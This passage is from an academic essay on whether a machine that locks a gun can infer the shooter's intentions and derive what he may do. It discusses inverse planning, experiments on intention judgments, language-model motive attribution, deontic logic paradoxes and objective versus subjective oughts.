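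The second act, following the attacker, is informative because a defender would rarely do it, but the result depends heavily on how rarely. If frightened defenders follow with probability 0.2, perhaps to make sure that the attacker is leaving, the resulting probability falls from 0.84 to 0.57. How high it must be before the machine may lock the gun is a separate question.

Those probabilities also depend on what else he could have done. If the other person has backed towards the only exit, a defender who wants to leave will walk the same way as an attacker. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that an observer has to identify the alternatives before reasoning this way, and that standard tests of inverse planning usually skip this step. The tests supply the alternatives in advance, which makes the task much easier than the one in the car park.

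Knowing that a man is attacking still leaves open which harms he intends. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues deal with this by combining inverse planning with their definition of intention. Apart from the rescaling, their formula is

P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I)

where A is the observed act, I the person's intention, D his desires and N the moral norms he follows. Their program picks possible desires and norms at random, according to the prior, and works out what a person with those desires and norms would intend and do. If the predicted act matches the observed one, it keeps the sample, and otherwise it throws it away. The remaining samples show how probable each intention is.

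Norms matter because they can explain an act that otherwise looks malicious. Suppose a man diverts a trolley from his brother onto two strangers. He may want the strangers dead, but more likely he thinks people should put their family first. If he instead diverts it from two strangers onto his brother, he may believe all lives count equally, or he may want his brother dead.

The program also evaluates whole plans. Suppose someone turns a trolley away from one person and towards five, intending to throw a second switch that will send it onto an empty track. A machine that evaluated only the first switch would classify the act as terrible. The man in the car park may have a similar plan if he raises his gun hoping that the other person will run away and he won't have to fire.

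### What people infer about Hank

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their program against the judgments of 100 people recruited online. Each participant read trolley stories in which a man called Hank throws a switch. The stories came in 11 versions, which differed in how many people were on each track and whether Hank's brother was among them. For each story, participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the act was morally permissible, whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to estimate how much more he valued his loved ones than other people.

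In every combination, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save than to kill. They most often suspected that he intended to kill when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed his brother. The program's predictions correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.97. It predicted permissibility by giving a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the balance of lives.

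The correlation is impressive, but the program had five adjustable parameters, and the correlation was measured on the same answers used to set them. A version with three parameters did nearly as well, at 0.95, so the extra flexibility is less likely to explain the result. More importantly, all 11 stories used the simple side track, where the harm is never a means. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch there less permissible. So the experiment did not test whether the program's distinction between a means and a side effect matches people's answers about intention.

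More recent work has extended this approach to physical tasks. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent make its first move in arranging coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. In other trials they inferred actions instead of goals. Across both tasks, the predictions of a planning model called GenEA had a correlation of 0.88 with their judgments, higher than any alternative tested. But choosing between two arrangements of blocks is far easier than working out what someone wants in a fight.

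### Presuming good intentions

Participants in the 2015 experiment could be generous to Hank only because they already thought that few people want to kill strangers. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested this assumption directly in *Presumed Innocent?*. They told adults about a man who diverts a trolley from five people to one, and asked whether he did it to save the five or to kill the one. Some participants learned nothing about his intention, some learned that he wanted to save the five, and others learned that he wanted to kill the one.

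Of the 60 people who learned nothing about his intention, 59 said that he acted to save the five. So did 53 of the 54 who learned that he meant well, and even 18 of the 55 who learned that he wanted to kill.

Perhaps participants reasoned that someone who likes killing would have let the trolley hit five people. To test this, Levine and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that the man saved one person by killing five. Of 57 people who learned nothing about his intention, 54 still thought he acted to save the one, but only 17 thought the act was permissible.

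Levine and colleagues call this assumption a good intention prior. It may appear early in life. They told preschool children about a girl who puts up a gate to keep a squirrel away from five children's cookies, so the squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. Of the 50 children who were told nothing about her intention, 33 said she did not make that child sad on purpose, compared with only 5 of the 36 who were told she had meant to cause the harm.

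A programmer might build this presumption into the machine as a low prior for attack, but the experiments do not show how low it should be. Although 59 of 60 people chose "to save the five", this does not mean that any of them thought it 98 per cent likely, and they could not answer "both". If the prior for attack in the car park were as low as 0.02, raising the gun and following the other person would increase the probability of attack only to 0.30.

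The presumption that a person intends the good effects of an action also applies only once the observer knows those effects. Participants knew that the switch would save five people. In the car park, the machine does not know whether the shot will save anyone, because it does not know whether the other person is an attacker.

### One behaviour, many minds

Inverse planning assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records how much he values each act in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of his skill, biases and mistakes. If π is his policy, meaning what he does in every situation, then

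p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's policy π (what the person does in each situation) and has to recover both the reward function R (what the person wants) and the planner p (how the person turns R into π). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever the person wants, which proves the result. More observations of behaviour cannot help, since the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

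Scientists often respond to such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and argue that it does not favour the sensible answer. Suppose the man in the car park follows the person who is backing away. These explanations all fit:

- He wants to hurt the other person and is fairly good at getting what he wants.
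- He wants *not* to hurt the other person, and reliably chooses whatever serves his wishes worst.
- He wants nothing, and his body simply goes through these movements.
- He values each of these movements for its own sake.

The second explanation is barely longer than the first, because it only reverses the first's preferences and planner. The third and fourth are likely to be shorter than the first, because they only have to describe his behaviour, while a realistic account also has to describe his biases.

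The man's behaviour does not rule out the last three explanations. We reject them because we already assume that people are roughly rational and want recognisable things. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that a machine must have them built in. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions. So the theorem does not rule out inferring intentions, provided that someone gives the machine a good account of how people fall short of their aims.

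That account matters in the car park because a terrified defender may not think clearly, and may follow his attacker or keep firing after the danger has passed. If the machine's planner leaves out panic, the machine will infer that he wants to kill. The figure of 0.05 for a defender who follows is an assumption about how panic affects what defenders do.

The theorem is about preferences, but it also applies to intentions under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which derives intentions from preferences. It doesn't stop a machine from predicting whether the man will shoot, because an observer who knows his policy can predict his actions perfectly without knowing what he wants. So the theorem is a greater obstacle to enforcing double effect than to preventing violence.

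### Hiding and lying

Hank has no reason to hide what he is doing, but an attacker who knows that a machine controls his gun has a strong one. In the example, following the other person gave him away. Suppose he stays where he is and prepares to shoot from there. The machine expects attackers to stay put with probability 0.3 and defenders with probability 0.95, so its estimate that he is attacking *falls* from 0.27 to about 0.11. A machine that knew he was acting a part could avoid this error by assuming that he would stay put as often as a defender, but then his behaviour would tell it nothing and its estimate would remain at 0.27. (Some cases will defeat any observer, however clever.)

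Asking him is not much better. If 99 per cent of defenders and 95 per cent of attackers would say "I'm defending myself", hearing it lowers the probability of attack only from 0.27 to 0.26. Updating the probability this way is still better than following DCEC's rule for testimony, under which the machine would believe that he believes what he says. A confession would be much stronger evidence, because few defenders would make one. A threat can be ambiguous, since either a defender or an attacker might say "come any closer and I'll shoot".

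Courts have the same difficulty. Ashton quotes the trial judge in R v Moloney, an English murder case, who told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off and look into his mind". They had to decide from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Ashton adds that the more obvious a result is, the harder it is to believe a defendant who claims not to have foreseen it. But a jury decides long after the act, hears witnesses on both sides and can deliberate for days.

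### Do language models infer intentions as people do?

Someone has to give an inverse planner the possible goals, alternatives and probabilities, and no programmer can list them for every situation. Language models may help, because they have learned from many descriptions of how people behave. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* suggests using a language model to estimate how likely an act is given a goal, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* proposes using language models to approximate how people think of alternatives.

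Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compared language models working alone with the same models inside an inverse planner. With GPT-4o, the combined system's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. No model working alone gave answers that correlated significantly with the observer's, even when it reasoned step by step. Even a small model, LLaMA 3-8B, did better when the program calculated the final probabilities. But the study had no human answers for its task, so it is only indirect evidence that the system agrees with people.

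The distinction between means and side effects has been harder for language models. In 2024, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* compared GPT-4 and Claude 2 with people on 80 versions of ten moral dilemmas. Harm was rated more intentional and less permissible when it was a necessary means than when it was a side effect. Both models' permissibility ratings correlated with people's, but their intention ratings correlated less strongly, partly because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. Those models are now several generations old, and their training as cautious assistants may have made them less likely to rate harm as intended.

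Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested five later models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on a question about motives. A doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Wu and Dreher compared the models' ratings with those of two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. Across the four situations, the smaller group's average ratings of the doctor's moral character correlated with the models' averages at 0.90 to 0.95, but a correlation based on only four averages can easily be high.

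The models' judgments about why the doctor spoke up differed from people's. The table shows how much the average ratings, on a six-point scale, change when the doctor reports the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wants to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

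People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, but they did not think he was keener to help others and were more likely to suspect him of hostility. Every model rated him as more helpful, and none showed as large an increase in suspected hostility as people did. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less closely linked to judgments of character than they were in people.

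This evidence is limited because a motive is not quite an intention, billing fraud is very different from a gunfight, and newer models may do better than these five, which all date from before 2026. Still, a supervising machine most needs to detect hostility, and these models detected less of it than people did while reaching similar moral verdicts. Checking only the verdicts would not have revealed the difference. Asking a model to explain its answer might not reveal it either, since, as Wu and Dreher point out, the explanation need not reflect what produced the answer.

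A machine could agree perfectly with people about what someone intended and still be wrong. Hank and the doctor are fictional, so there is no fact about what either of them intended, and the experiments can only compare one observer's guess with another's. To measure how often a machine is right about real attackers and defenders, researchers would need recordings of confrontations and some independent way to establish what the people in them intended. Court cases might provide both, but courts also infer intentions largely from conduct.

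## Can a machine know what is forbidden and what is permitted?

Suppose the machine has somehow established that the man in the car park only wants to survive. It still has to determine whether he may fire. This requires applying general rules to one particular shot, so it is harder than it looks, even though people write their rules down and an engineer can load them into the machine in advance.

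### From a code to a verdict

Take an invented code with three rules:

1. Nobody may fire a gun at another person.
2. A person may fire at someone who is attacking him with lethal force.
3. A person may not fire at an attacker if he can safely get away.

The second rule is an exception to the first, and the third is an exception to the second. The machine has to know this, because if it treats the rules as independent, they forbid and permit the same shot by a defender. It also has to know the facts that trigger each rule. For example, the defender may fire if a parked van blocks the exit, but not if the exit is open.

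Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) describe what a machine needs for such a derivation in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. One set of formulas states the ethical code, another states general truths unrelated to ethics, such as how moments follow one another, and a third describes the robot's workplace, including the floor plan of its hospital. A prover reasons from all three together. They expected no more than about four million formulas in total, and thought computers could already search that many fast enough.

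A floor plan rarely changes, but in the car park the third set has to describe what two men are doing at that moment, and something has to decide whether a raised knife at ten metres counts as "attacking with lethal force".

In 2006, people also had to translate the code into logic by hand, because no machine could work directly from English. Language models can now read a code in English and suggest formulas for it. This saves labour, but if the translation is wrong, the prover can reach a wrong verdict through a valid proof.

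### The man who has already fired

Standard deontic logic is the usual starting point for deriving duties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, it adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If p is a theorem, so is Op. This makes logical truths obligatory, which is odd but mostly a technical convenience.

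In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic cannot describe someone who has failed to do his duty. His example has four sentences, where g means that Jones goes to help his neighbours and t means that he tells them he is coming.

| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go. | Og |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| 3 | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O¬t |
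| 4 | He does not go. | ¬g |

All four can plainly be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Yet the formulas lead to a contradiction:

5. Og → Ot: from 2, by the first principle
6. Ot: from 1 and 5
7. O¬t: from 3 and 4
8. ¬O¬t: from 6, by the second principle, which contradicts 7

The same thing can happen in the car park. The man ought not to shoot anyone. It ought to be that if he shoots nobody, he doesn't call an ambulance, because nobody needs one. If he does shoot someone, he ought to call an ambulance. These rules are consistent until he shoots. After that, the machine can prove both that he ought to call an ambulance and that he ought not to. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it can also prove that he may shoot again.

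Writing the two conditionals in the same way does not help, because one of the four sentences then follows from another. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1 alone, and so does "it ought to be that if Jones stays at home, he burns down his neighbours' house". If sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4 alone, and so does any other statement that he has a duty if he goes.

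A program can detect these faults. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translated a version about a thief and his punishment into input for a theorem prover called Hyper. Hyper found the contradiction in the first formalisation, and the same method can show when one rule follows from another. An engineer could check a gun's code this way before installing it. But the thief's rules contradict each other only when the premises include his stealing, so the engineer would have to test the code on cases where someone breaks it.

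Another quick fix is to drop the second principle and let duties conflict. But the remaining principles then imply that if even one pair of duties conflicts, everything is obligatory. For any q, ¬t → (t → q) is a theorem, so it is obligatory, and applying the first principle twice, to O¬t and then Ot, yields Oq. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that, oddly, if you break a promise and ought to apologise, the logic also implies that you ought to keep the promise *and* apologise for breaking it. Likewise, the man in the car park ought to shoot nobody and call an ambulance for the victim.

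Contrary-to-duty obligations are duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, such as duties to apologise, pay compensation or limit the damage. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded in 2006 that their method did not yet handle these obligations. They had designed their robots to do only what is permissible, but had not provided for situations where someone else had already done wrong. They expected this to matter because the robots would work with humans, some of whom would fail in their duties. A supervising machine has an even greater need to handle these obligations, because its purpose is to deal with people who are breaking the rules.

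### Duties with conditions and rules with exceptions

The usual repair is a dyadic obligation, O(q | p), which means "if p, then q ought to be". Logicians treat it as a single operator instead of building it from O and an ordinary "if". DCEC's obligation operator is also dyadic. On an early account by Bengt Hansson, O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best situations in which p holds. Jones tells his neighbours in the best situations in which he goes, but not in the best situations in which he stays at home. These two duties are compatible because they have different conditions.

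The machine still has to derive what a person ought to do now from a conditional duty. Factual detachment derives Oq from O(q | p) when p is true, while deontic detachment does so when p *ought* to be true. Jones does not go, so factual detachment implies that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. But he ought to go, so deontic detachment implies that he ought to tell them. Accepting both rules without restriction therefore brings back the contradiction.

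Factual detachment has a grim consequence even on its own. In Forrester's 1984 example, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he will in fact kill her, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could leave her alone. A machine that used this rule might see a man take aim, predict that he will fire, and conclude that he has a duty to aim for the legs. Using deontic detachment instead avoids this, but then a man who has shot someone never acquires an unconditional duty to call an ambulance.

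Logicians who prefer deontic detachment therefore often add a restricted form of the factual rule, which applies only if p is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. This works well for a machine that can lock guns. Before the man fires, the shooting is not settled, because the machine can still lock his gun, and his duty is not to fire. Once he has shot someone, that fact is settled, and he ought to call an ambulance.

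However, a person's duties depend on how "settled" is defined. In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's system, as described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "actual" duties depend on what is fixed given people's decisions, and "ideal" duties depend on what would be fixed whatever they decided. If you have decided to break your promise to help a friend on Friday, your ideal duty is to keep it and not apologise, but your actual duty is to apologise.

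Suppose the man in the car park has firmly decided to fire. On this account his firing is already fixed in the first sense, so the machine can derive an ideal duty not to fire but no actual one. If it enforced only actual duties, it would excuse the people most determined to kill, so it would have to enforce ideal duties before the shot and actual duties after it. The encyclopedia's objections are that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here and that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action. The restricted rule is simpler and is enough for the gun guard, provided that merely deciding to fire does not count as settling the matter.

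An alternative is to write the code as defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. With defeasible rules, the machine can conclude that the man may not fire, withdraw this when it detects the other person's knife, and return to it when it detects the open exit. Similarly, it can withdraw the conclusion that Jones must tell the neighbours when it learns that he is staying at home. Defeasible rules can also handle duties of unequal weight, since the duty to get your choking child to hospital defeats the duty to keep a lunch appointment.

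*Rightful Machines* proposes a method of this kind, answer set programming, for machines that face conflicting obligations. But neither the method nor the logic determines which rule takes priority. Someone has to include the priorities in the code, and lawmakers often leave them out.

### When the code is silent

Suppose the man wants to fire a warning shot into the air. The three invented rules cover only shots at people, so they neither forbid this shot nor grant permission for it. Legal theorists would say he has a weak permission, because no rule forbids the shot, but not a strong permission, which a rule would have to grant.

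Standard deontic logic doesn't allow for gaps in a code, because one of its theorems is that everything is obligatory, optional or forbidden. One solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to add an operator meaning "according to the code". The machine can then accept that, according to the code, a warning shot is obligatory, optional or forbidden, even if the code doesn't settle which.

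But the gun must either lock or not, so the machine needs a further rule for gaps. Under "whatever is not forbidden is allowed", the man can fire his warning shot. Under "whatever is not allowed is forbidden", the gun locks. The man's intentions and the machine's code and facts are the same in both cases. The two ways of correcting the faulty clause C1 in the formal version of double effect differ in the same way.

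Bringsjord's group has used both rules. The hospital robots of 2006 may perform only actions that a prover can show to be permissible, so they may not do anything the code doesn't cover. In the El Paso story, Bringsjord and colleagues write that the rifle can be used only for very specific purposes in very specific environments, which is just as strict. In their simulation of the gunman, though, the gun locks only if the prover shows that firing is forbidden and then finds no excuse for it. If the code didn't cover firing, the gun would stay unlocked.

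The strict rule suits the hospital, because a robot has to stop and consult people when its prover cannot reach a verdict. There is no time for that in the car park, where a gap in the code could get a defender killed. The lenient rule is also dangerous, because it permits anything the engineer forgets to prohibit. It also makes permissions depend on how much time the prover has to search.

Governatori (2025) notes that weak permission is especially unclear when duties conflict. Suppose one rule requires a Ranger to shoot an armed attacker, another requires him not to fire into a crowd, and the code does not rank them. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins consider three answers to such a conflict. For the Ranger, this means that he may either fire or hold his fire, that he may do neither, or that the code has a gap. They reject the second answer, under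 which he breaks the law whatever he does, because they assume the code's obligations are consistent. If he may do either, his gun should stay unlocked. If there is a gap, the outcome again depends on the rule for gaps.

### Four codes for two hospital robots

A prover can also compare whole codes. The 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues describes an example that members of the group had implemented the year before. Two robots work the night shift in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support, who is expected to recover, and could switch it off so that five other people can have her organs. The second looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay his expensive medication to save money. There are four possible codes:

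| Code | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| J | ought to end life support | no rule |
| J* | ought to end life support | ought to delay the medication |
| O | no rule | ought not to delay the medication |
| O* | ought not to end life support | ought not to delay the medication |

Here O and O* are names of codes, not operators. The researchers ranked the four possible outcomes, from both patients getting proper care (the best) to one dying and the other suffering (the worst). They then tested each code with a prover, which could derive the best outcome only for O*. Code O fails because it doesn't cover life support, so nothing in it forbids the first robot from killing its patient.

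Furbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with Hyper in standard deontic logic and got the same result, though their test establishes something slightly different. It checks whether the best outcome occurs in every situation in which the robots do what they ought, whereas the original version needs a premise that the robots fulfil their obligations, at least those of an especially strict kind. An engineer can try to build robots that make this premise true. Nobody can assume that the man in the car park will fulfil his obligations, so in his case a proof that a code leads to the best outcome shows only what would happen if he obeyed it.

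The example also does not show that O* is morally right. The prover selected it because people had already ranked the outcomes. If a ruthless administrator reversed the ranking, the same procedure would select J*, with an equally good proof.

### Deriving rules from reasons

Instead of choosing an ethical code, a programmer could try to derive one. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, start from the idea that people act for reasons. They write an act and its reasons as an action plan, C ⇒ A, where C contains the conditions that the person takes to justify doing A. Their example is a shopper who wants a new watch, sees that he can get away with stealing one, and steals it.

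If these reasons justify the theft for him, they justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. So Hooker and Kim ask whether he can rationally believe that his reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same. In their notation, an action plan of agent a passes this generalisation test only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The shopper fails because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, the shop would lock its watches behind glass, and he could no longer get away with it.

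The result of the test depends on describing the person's reasons correctly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. Few drivers are ever in this position, so a rule that mentions the meeting passes the test. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time. If every driver used the siren for that reason, the city would crack down, so the plan fails. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the person's reasoning.

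An action plan must also not interfere with other people's action plans, and the agent must be able to rationally believe that no other acceptable act would produce more utility. The ban on interference has exceptions that are useful for a machine that blocks acts. Stopping a bicycle thief does not violate his autonomy, because his plan was unethical. Pulling someone out of the path of a car he has not seen does not violate his autonomy either, because he planned to cross only if the road was clear. By the same reasoning, a machine can lock a man's gun without interfering with his plan if he plans to shoot only when under attack and the machine can see that the other person is holding a phone.

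Hooker and Kim designed their tests for programmers, whom they regard as the agents responsible for a machine's rules. To use the tests on the man in the car park, the machine would need his real reasons in their most general form. It would then have to meet the requirement about intentions *before* it could meet the requirement about forbiddenness. It would also need to know what he can rationally believe. This is stricter than the revised version of double effect, which counts what a person actually believes, so a fanatic's sincere but irrational conviction that his shot will do good would not get him through the utility test. (Whether duties should depend on a person's information at all is a separate question.)

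The generalisation test alone might not rule out an attack. A man who kills to avenge his brother, and does not care whether he gets caught, could carry out his plan even if everyone in his position did the same. The ban on interference has to rule out the killing, which it does because death ends all the victim's plans. But if the victim is about to commit murder, the ban does not protect that plan, so the machine again has to know who is attacking whom.

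Hooker and Kim claim to have removed any reliance on moral intuition. They criticise a system by Michael and Susan Anderson that learned its principles from ethicists' judgments. In one of its cases, a machine has to decide whether to tell a supervisor that a patient has refused a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable. The Andersons, relying on two biomedical ethicists, think that telling would violate his autonomy. Hooker and Kim think it would not, because it interferes with nothing he plans to do. If telling would make him lose privileges he plans to use, they would require his informed consent. Their verdict relies on a notion of interference that they don't analyse. Someone who thinks that autonomy includes control over who knows about one's medical decisions could reject it, so the disagreement remains, but it is now about the premises from which the rules are derived.

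### Who chooses the code?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a norm from a statement about a norm. An official who tells a driver "you may park here for an hour" may be giving permission, while a passer-by who uses the same words is reporting a rule, and the report is true or false. Like the passer-by, a supervising machine reports rules. It can know that its code forbids a shot, but this does not establish that the shot is wrong.

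The gun proposal's formula for forbiddenness, O(a, t, σ, ¬φ), does not mention a code. Read literally, it means that the man really has the duty. Only true things can be known, so if the code is mistaken, the machine does not know that he has the duty, even if its proof contains no errors. It might still believe that he does, and the requirement allows belief in place of knowledge.

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues left the choice of ethical code to human overseers. They expressed no preference among ethical theories, and suggested that a hospital might combine a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers with a duty-based rule for mercy killing. Their only restriction was that engineers should not deploy robots in life-or-death situations if nobody can state the governing principles in clear English. That is a sensible minimum, but it excludes very little because people can state terrible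 principles clearly.

Bringsjord and colleagues take more of a position in the gun proposal. They consider the objection that a machine should enforce only the law, since mass shootings are illegal anyway. They reply partly by using an ethical hierarchy that Bringsjord introduced in 2015, which grades acts instead of only dividing them into forbidden and permitted. Following Leibniz, they put legal and ethical obligations on the same scale and treat legal ones as the weakest kind of moral obligation, so the same software can enforce the law alone. They prefer ethical correctness because they want their machines to act well even where the local law is "wildly divergent from standard Occidental ethical theories".

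A finer scale makes the forbiddenness requirement harder to apply. Clause C1 of double effect requires an act to rank as neutral or above, but people are often permitted to do less than they should. A man may be entitled to stay and defend himself when it would be better to apologise and leave. If a hierarchy places such an act below neutral, the clause rules out something that is not forbidden. The machine would need to know both where an act falls on the scale and which grades of wrongness justify locking a gun.

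Their argument against relying on the law is strong when the law is wicked. If a state allowed its police to shoot members of a minority, a machine that enforced only the law would leave the officers' guns unlocked. But "standard Occidental ethical theories" disagree with one another, and people outside the West may ask why those theories should control their guns. Many philosophers reject even the doctrine of double effect, on which the proposal relies. The designers also cannot safely leave the matter to experts. Hooker and Kim cite evidence that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, although they admit that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions directly.

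*Rightful Machines* objects to machines that reflect one group's ethical preferences, and proposes justice as the standard instead of ethics. People disagree about justice too, but there is a good reason to give the law a special role. Citizens can look it up, challenge it in court and vote to change it, and they can't do this with an ethical theory a manufacturer has installed in a gun. A designer could compromise by locking the gun only when both the law and the chosen ethical code forbid the shot. This would protect a lawful defender from a manufacturer's unusual moral views, but the police in the wicked state could still fire.

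## Whose information settles what the person ought to do?

Two observers can accept the same code and still disagree about what it requires, because they know different things. In a puzzle from the philosopher John Horty, someone places a coin on a table and covers it. A man may bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. He wins €10 for a correct bet, nothing for a wrong one, and €5 for not betting. Suppose he bets on tails, but a machine can see that the coin is heads up. Has he done something he ought not to have done?

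A toy gun in the car park could raise the same problem as the covered coin. Someone points it at the man, who cannot tell it from a real one and fires to save his life. A camera behind the other person shows that the gun is plastic. The man has killed someone who was no threat to him, but he had good reason to think he was about to die.

### Choices and histories

Horty works in stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), which treats time as a tree. Several histories pass through each moment, where a history is one complete way events might unfold. When a person chooses, he rules out some histories and leaves others open, since other people's choices also affect what happens. Person h sees to it that φ, written [h]φ, if φ is true in every history that his choice leaves open.

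If the coin is heads up and the man bets on heads, he sees to it that he wins. But he does not know this, because the coin could be tails up for all he knows, and the same bet would then lose. He *knowingly* sees to it that φ, written K[h]φ, only if his act guarantees φ in every situation that he cannot tell from the real one.

Horty derives duties by giving each history a value. One choice beats another if all its histories are at least as valuable as all of the other's, and the reverse is not true. A choice is optimal if no other choice beats it, and a person ought to see to it that φ if every optimal choice guarantees φ. When the coin is heads up, betting on heads is the only optimal choice, so the person ought to bet on heads. Betting on tails or not betting at all violates this duty.

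Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, describe three versions of the puzzle, which differ only in what the man gets for not betting. Each leads to trouble:

- If not betting pays €5, he knows that he ought to bet, because one of the two bets is sure to win. Yet betting may cost him a certain €5.
- If not betting pays €10, he has no duty to refrain, although a bet can never win him more than that and may win him nothing.
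- If not betting pays nothing, he knows that he ought to win, but he has no way of knowingly doing so.

### Two senses of "ought"

Their solution is to separate two oughts. The objective ought is Horty's original one, which depends on how the coin actually lies. The subjective ought depends on what the man can tell apart:

1. List every moment that he cannot distinguish from the actual one. Here there are two, one with the coin heads up and one with it tails up.
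2. Match his choices across these moments, so that betting on heads at one corresponds to betting on heads at the other.
3. One choice subjectively beats another if it is at least as good at every moment on the list, and the reverse is not true.
4. A choice is subjectively optimal if no other choice subjectively beats it.

He subjectively ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙ₛ[h]φ, if every subjectively optimal choice guarantees φ at every moment on the list. In symbols, [L]ₘ′ ⊆ |φ|ₘ′ for every subjectively optimal choice L and every listed moment m′. Here [L]ₘ′ is the set of histories that L's counterpart leaves open at m′, and |φ|ₘ′ is the set of histories through m′ in which φ is true.

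Step 3 compares choices one moment at a time. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan's *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* gives an example of why this matters. Suppose everyone, rich or poor, is better off exercising, but it is better to be rich and lazy than poor and fit. Someone who does not know whether he is rich should still exercise, because he gains from it either way. If we compared every outcome of exercising with every outcome of laziness, we would miss this.

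The table gives both oughts when the coin is heads up.

| Not betting pays | Objectively, he ought to | Subjectively, he ought to |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | bet on heads | do as he likes |
| €10 | bet on heads or not bet | not bet |
| €0 | bet on heads | bet on either side |

The last entry differs from the paper, which lists not betting among the subjectively optimal choices. By the paper's own definition, betting on either side is better than not betting, since he has nothing to lose. The solution works even with this correction, because he still has no subjective duty to *win*.

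An objective duty doesn't imply a subjective one, or vice versa. In the €5 version, the losing bet violates an objective duty but not a subjective one. In the €10 version, a man who bets on heads and wins violates only a subjective duty.

Horty's own solution labels choices with types such as "betting on heads", and gives virtually the same answers. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that people in his models cannot know which act they are performing, and that one of his conditions takes infinitely many axioms to express. Their logic needs only finitely many. Under two of these axioms, a person who subjectively ought to do something can knowingly do it and knows that he ought to. This means nobody can overlook a subjective duty, so the logic, like DCEC, may attribute to a panicking man conclusions he has not drawn.

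The gun proposal requires the machine to know whether φ is forbidden, but it does not specify whether the objective or the subjective ought applies, and the two require different evidence. To apply the objective ought, the machine has to see the coin. To apply the subjective ought, it must know whether the man has peeked, but it need not see the coin itself. The belief-based revision of double effect also directs the machine to the man's mind. In the car park, the machine must find out whether the gun is a toy if the objective ought applies, or what the man could see from where he stood if the subjective ought applies.

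### Counting the chances

The subjective ought ignores how likely each possibility is and how much is at stake. If the man gets €9.99 for not betting, he still has no duty to refrain, because a correct bet would win him one cent more. The consequences are much worse in the car park if a stranger takes out a phone and the man cannot completely rule out that it is a gun. Firing is better if it is a gun, so holding fire does not beat firing at every moment on his list. He therefore has no subjective duty to hold fire, however small the chance of a gun.

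The miners' puzzle has the same structure. Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, and we don't know which. We can block one shaft against a flood, which saves all ten if we choose correctly and none if we don't. Blocking neither saves nine. The subjective ought allows all three choices, but gambling with ten lives to save one more seems plainly wrong.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, introduces Deontic Action Model Logic to deal with such cases. Each possible world w has a number f(w) for how desirable it is. An act's expected deontic value is the average of these numbers over the n worlds that the agent would consider possible after the act:

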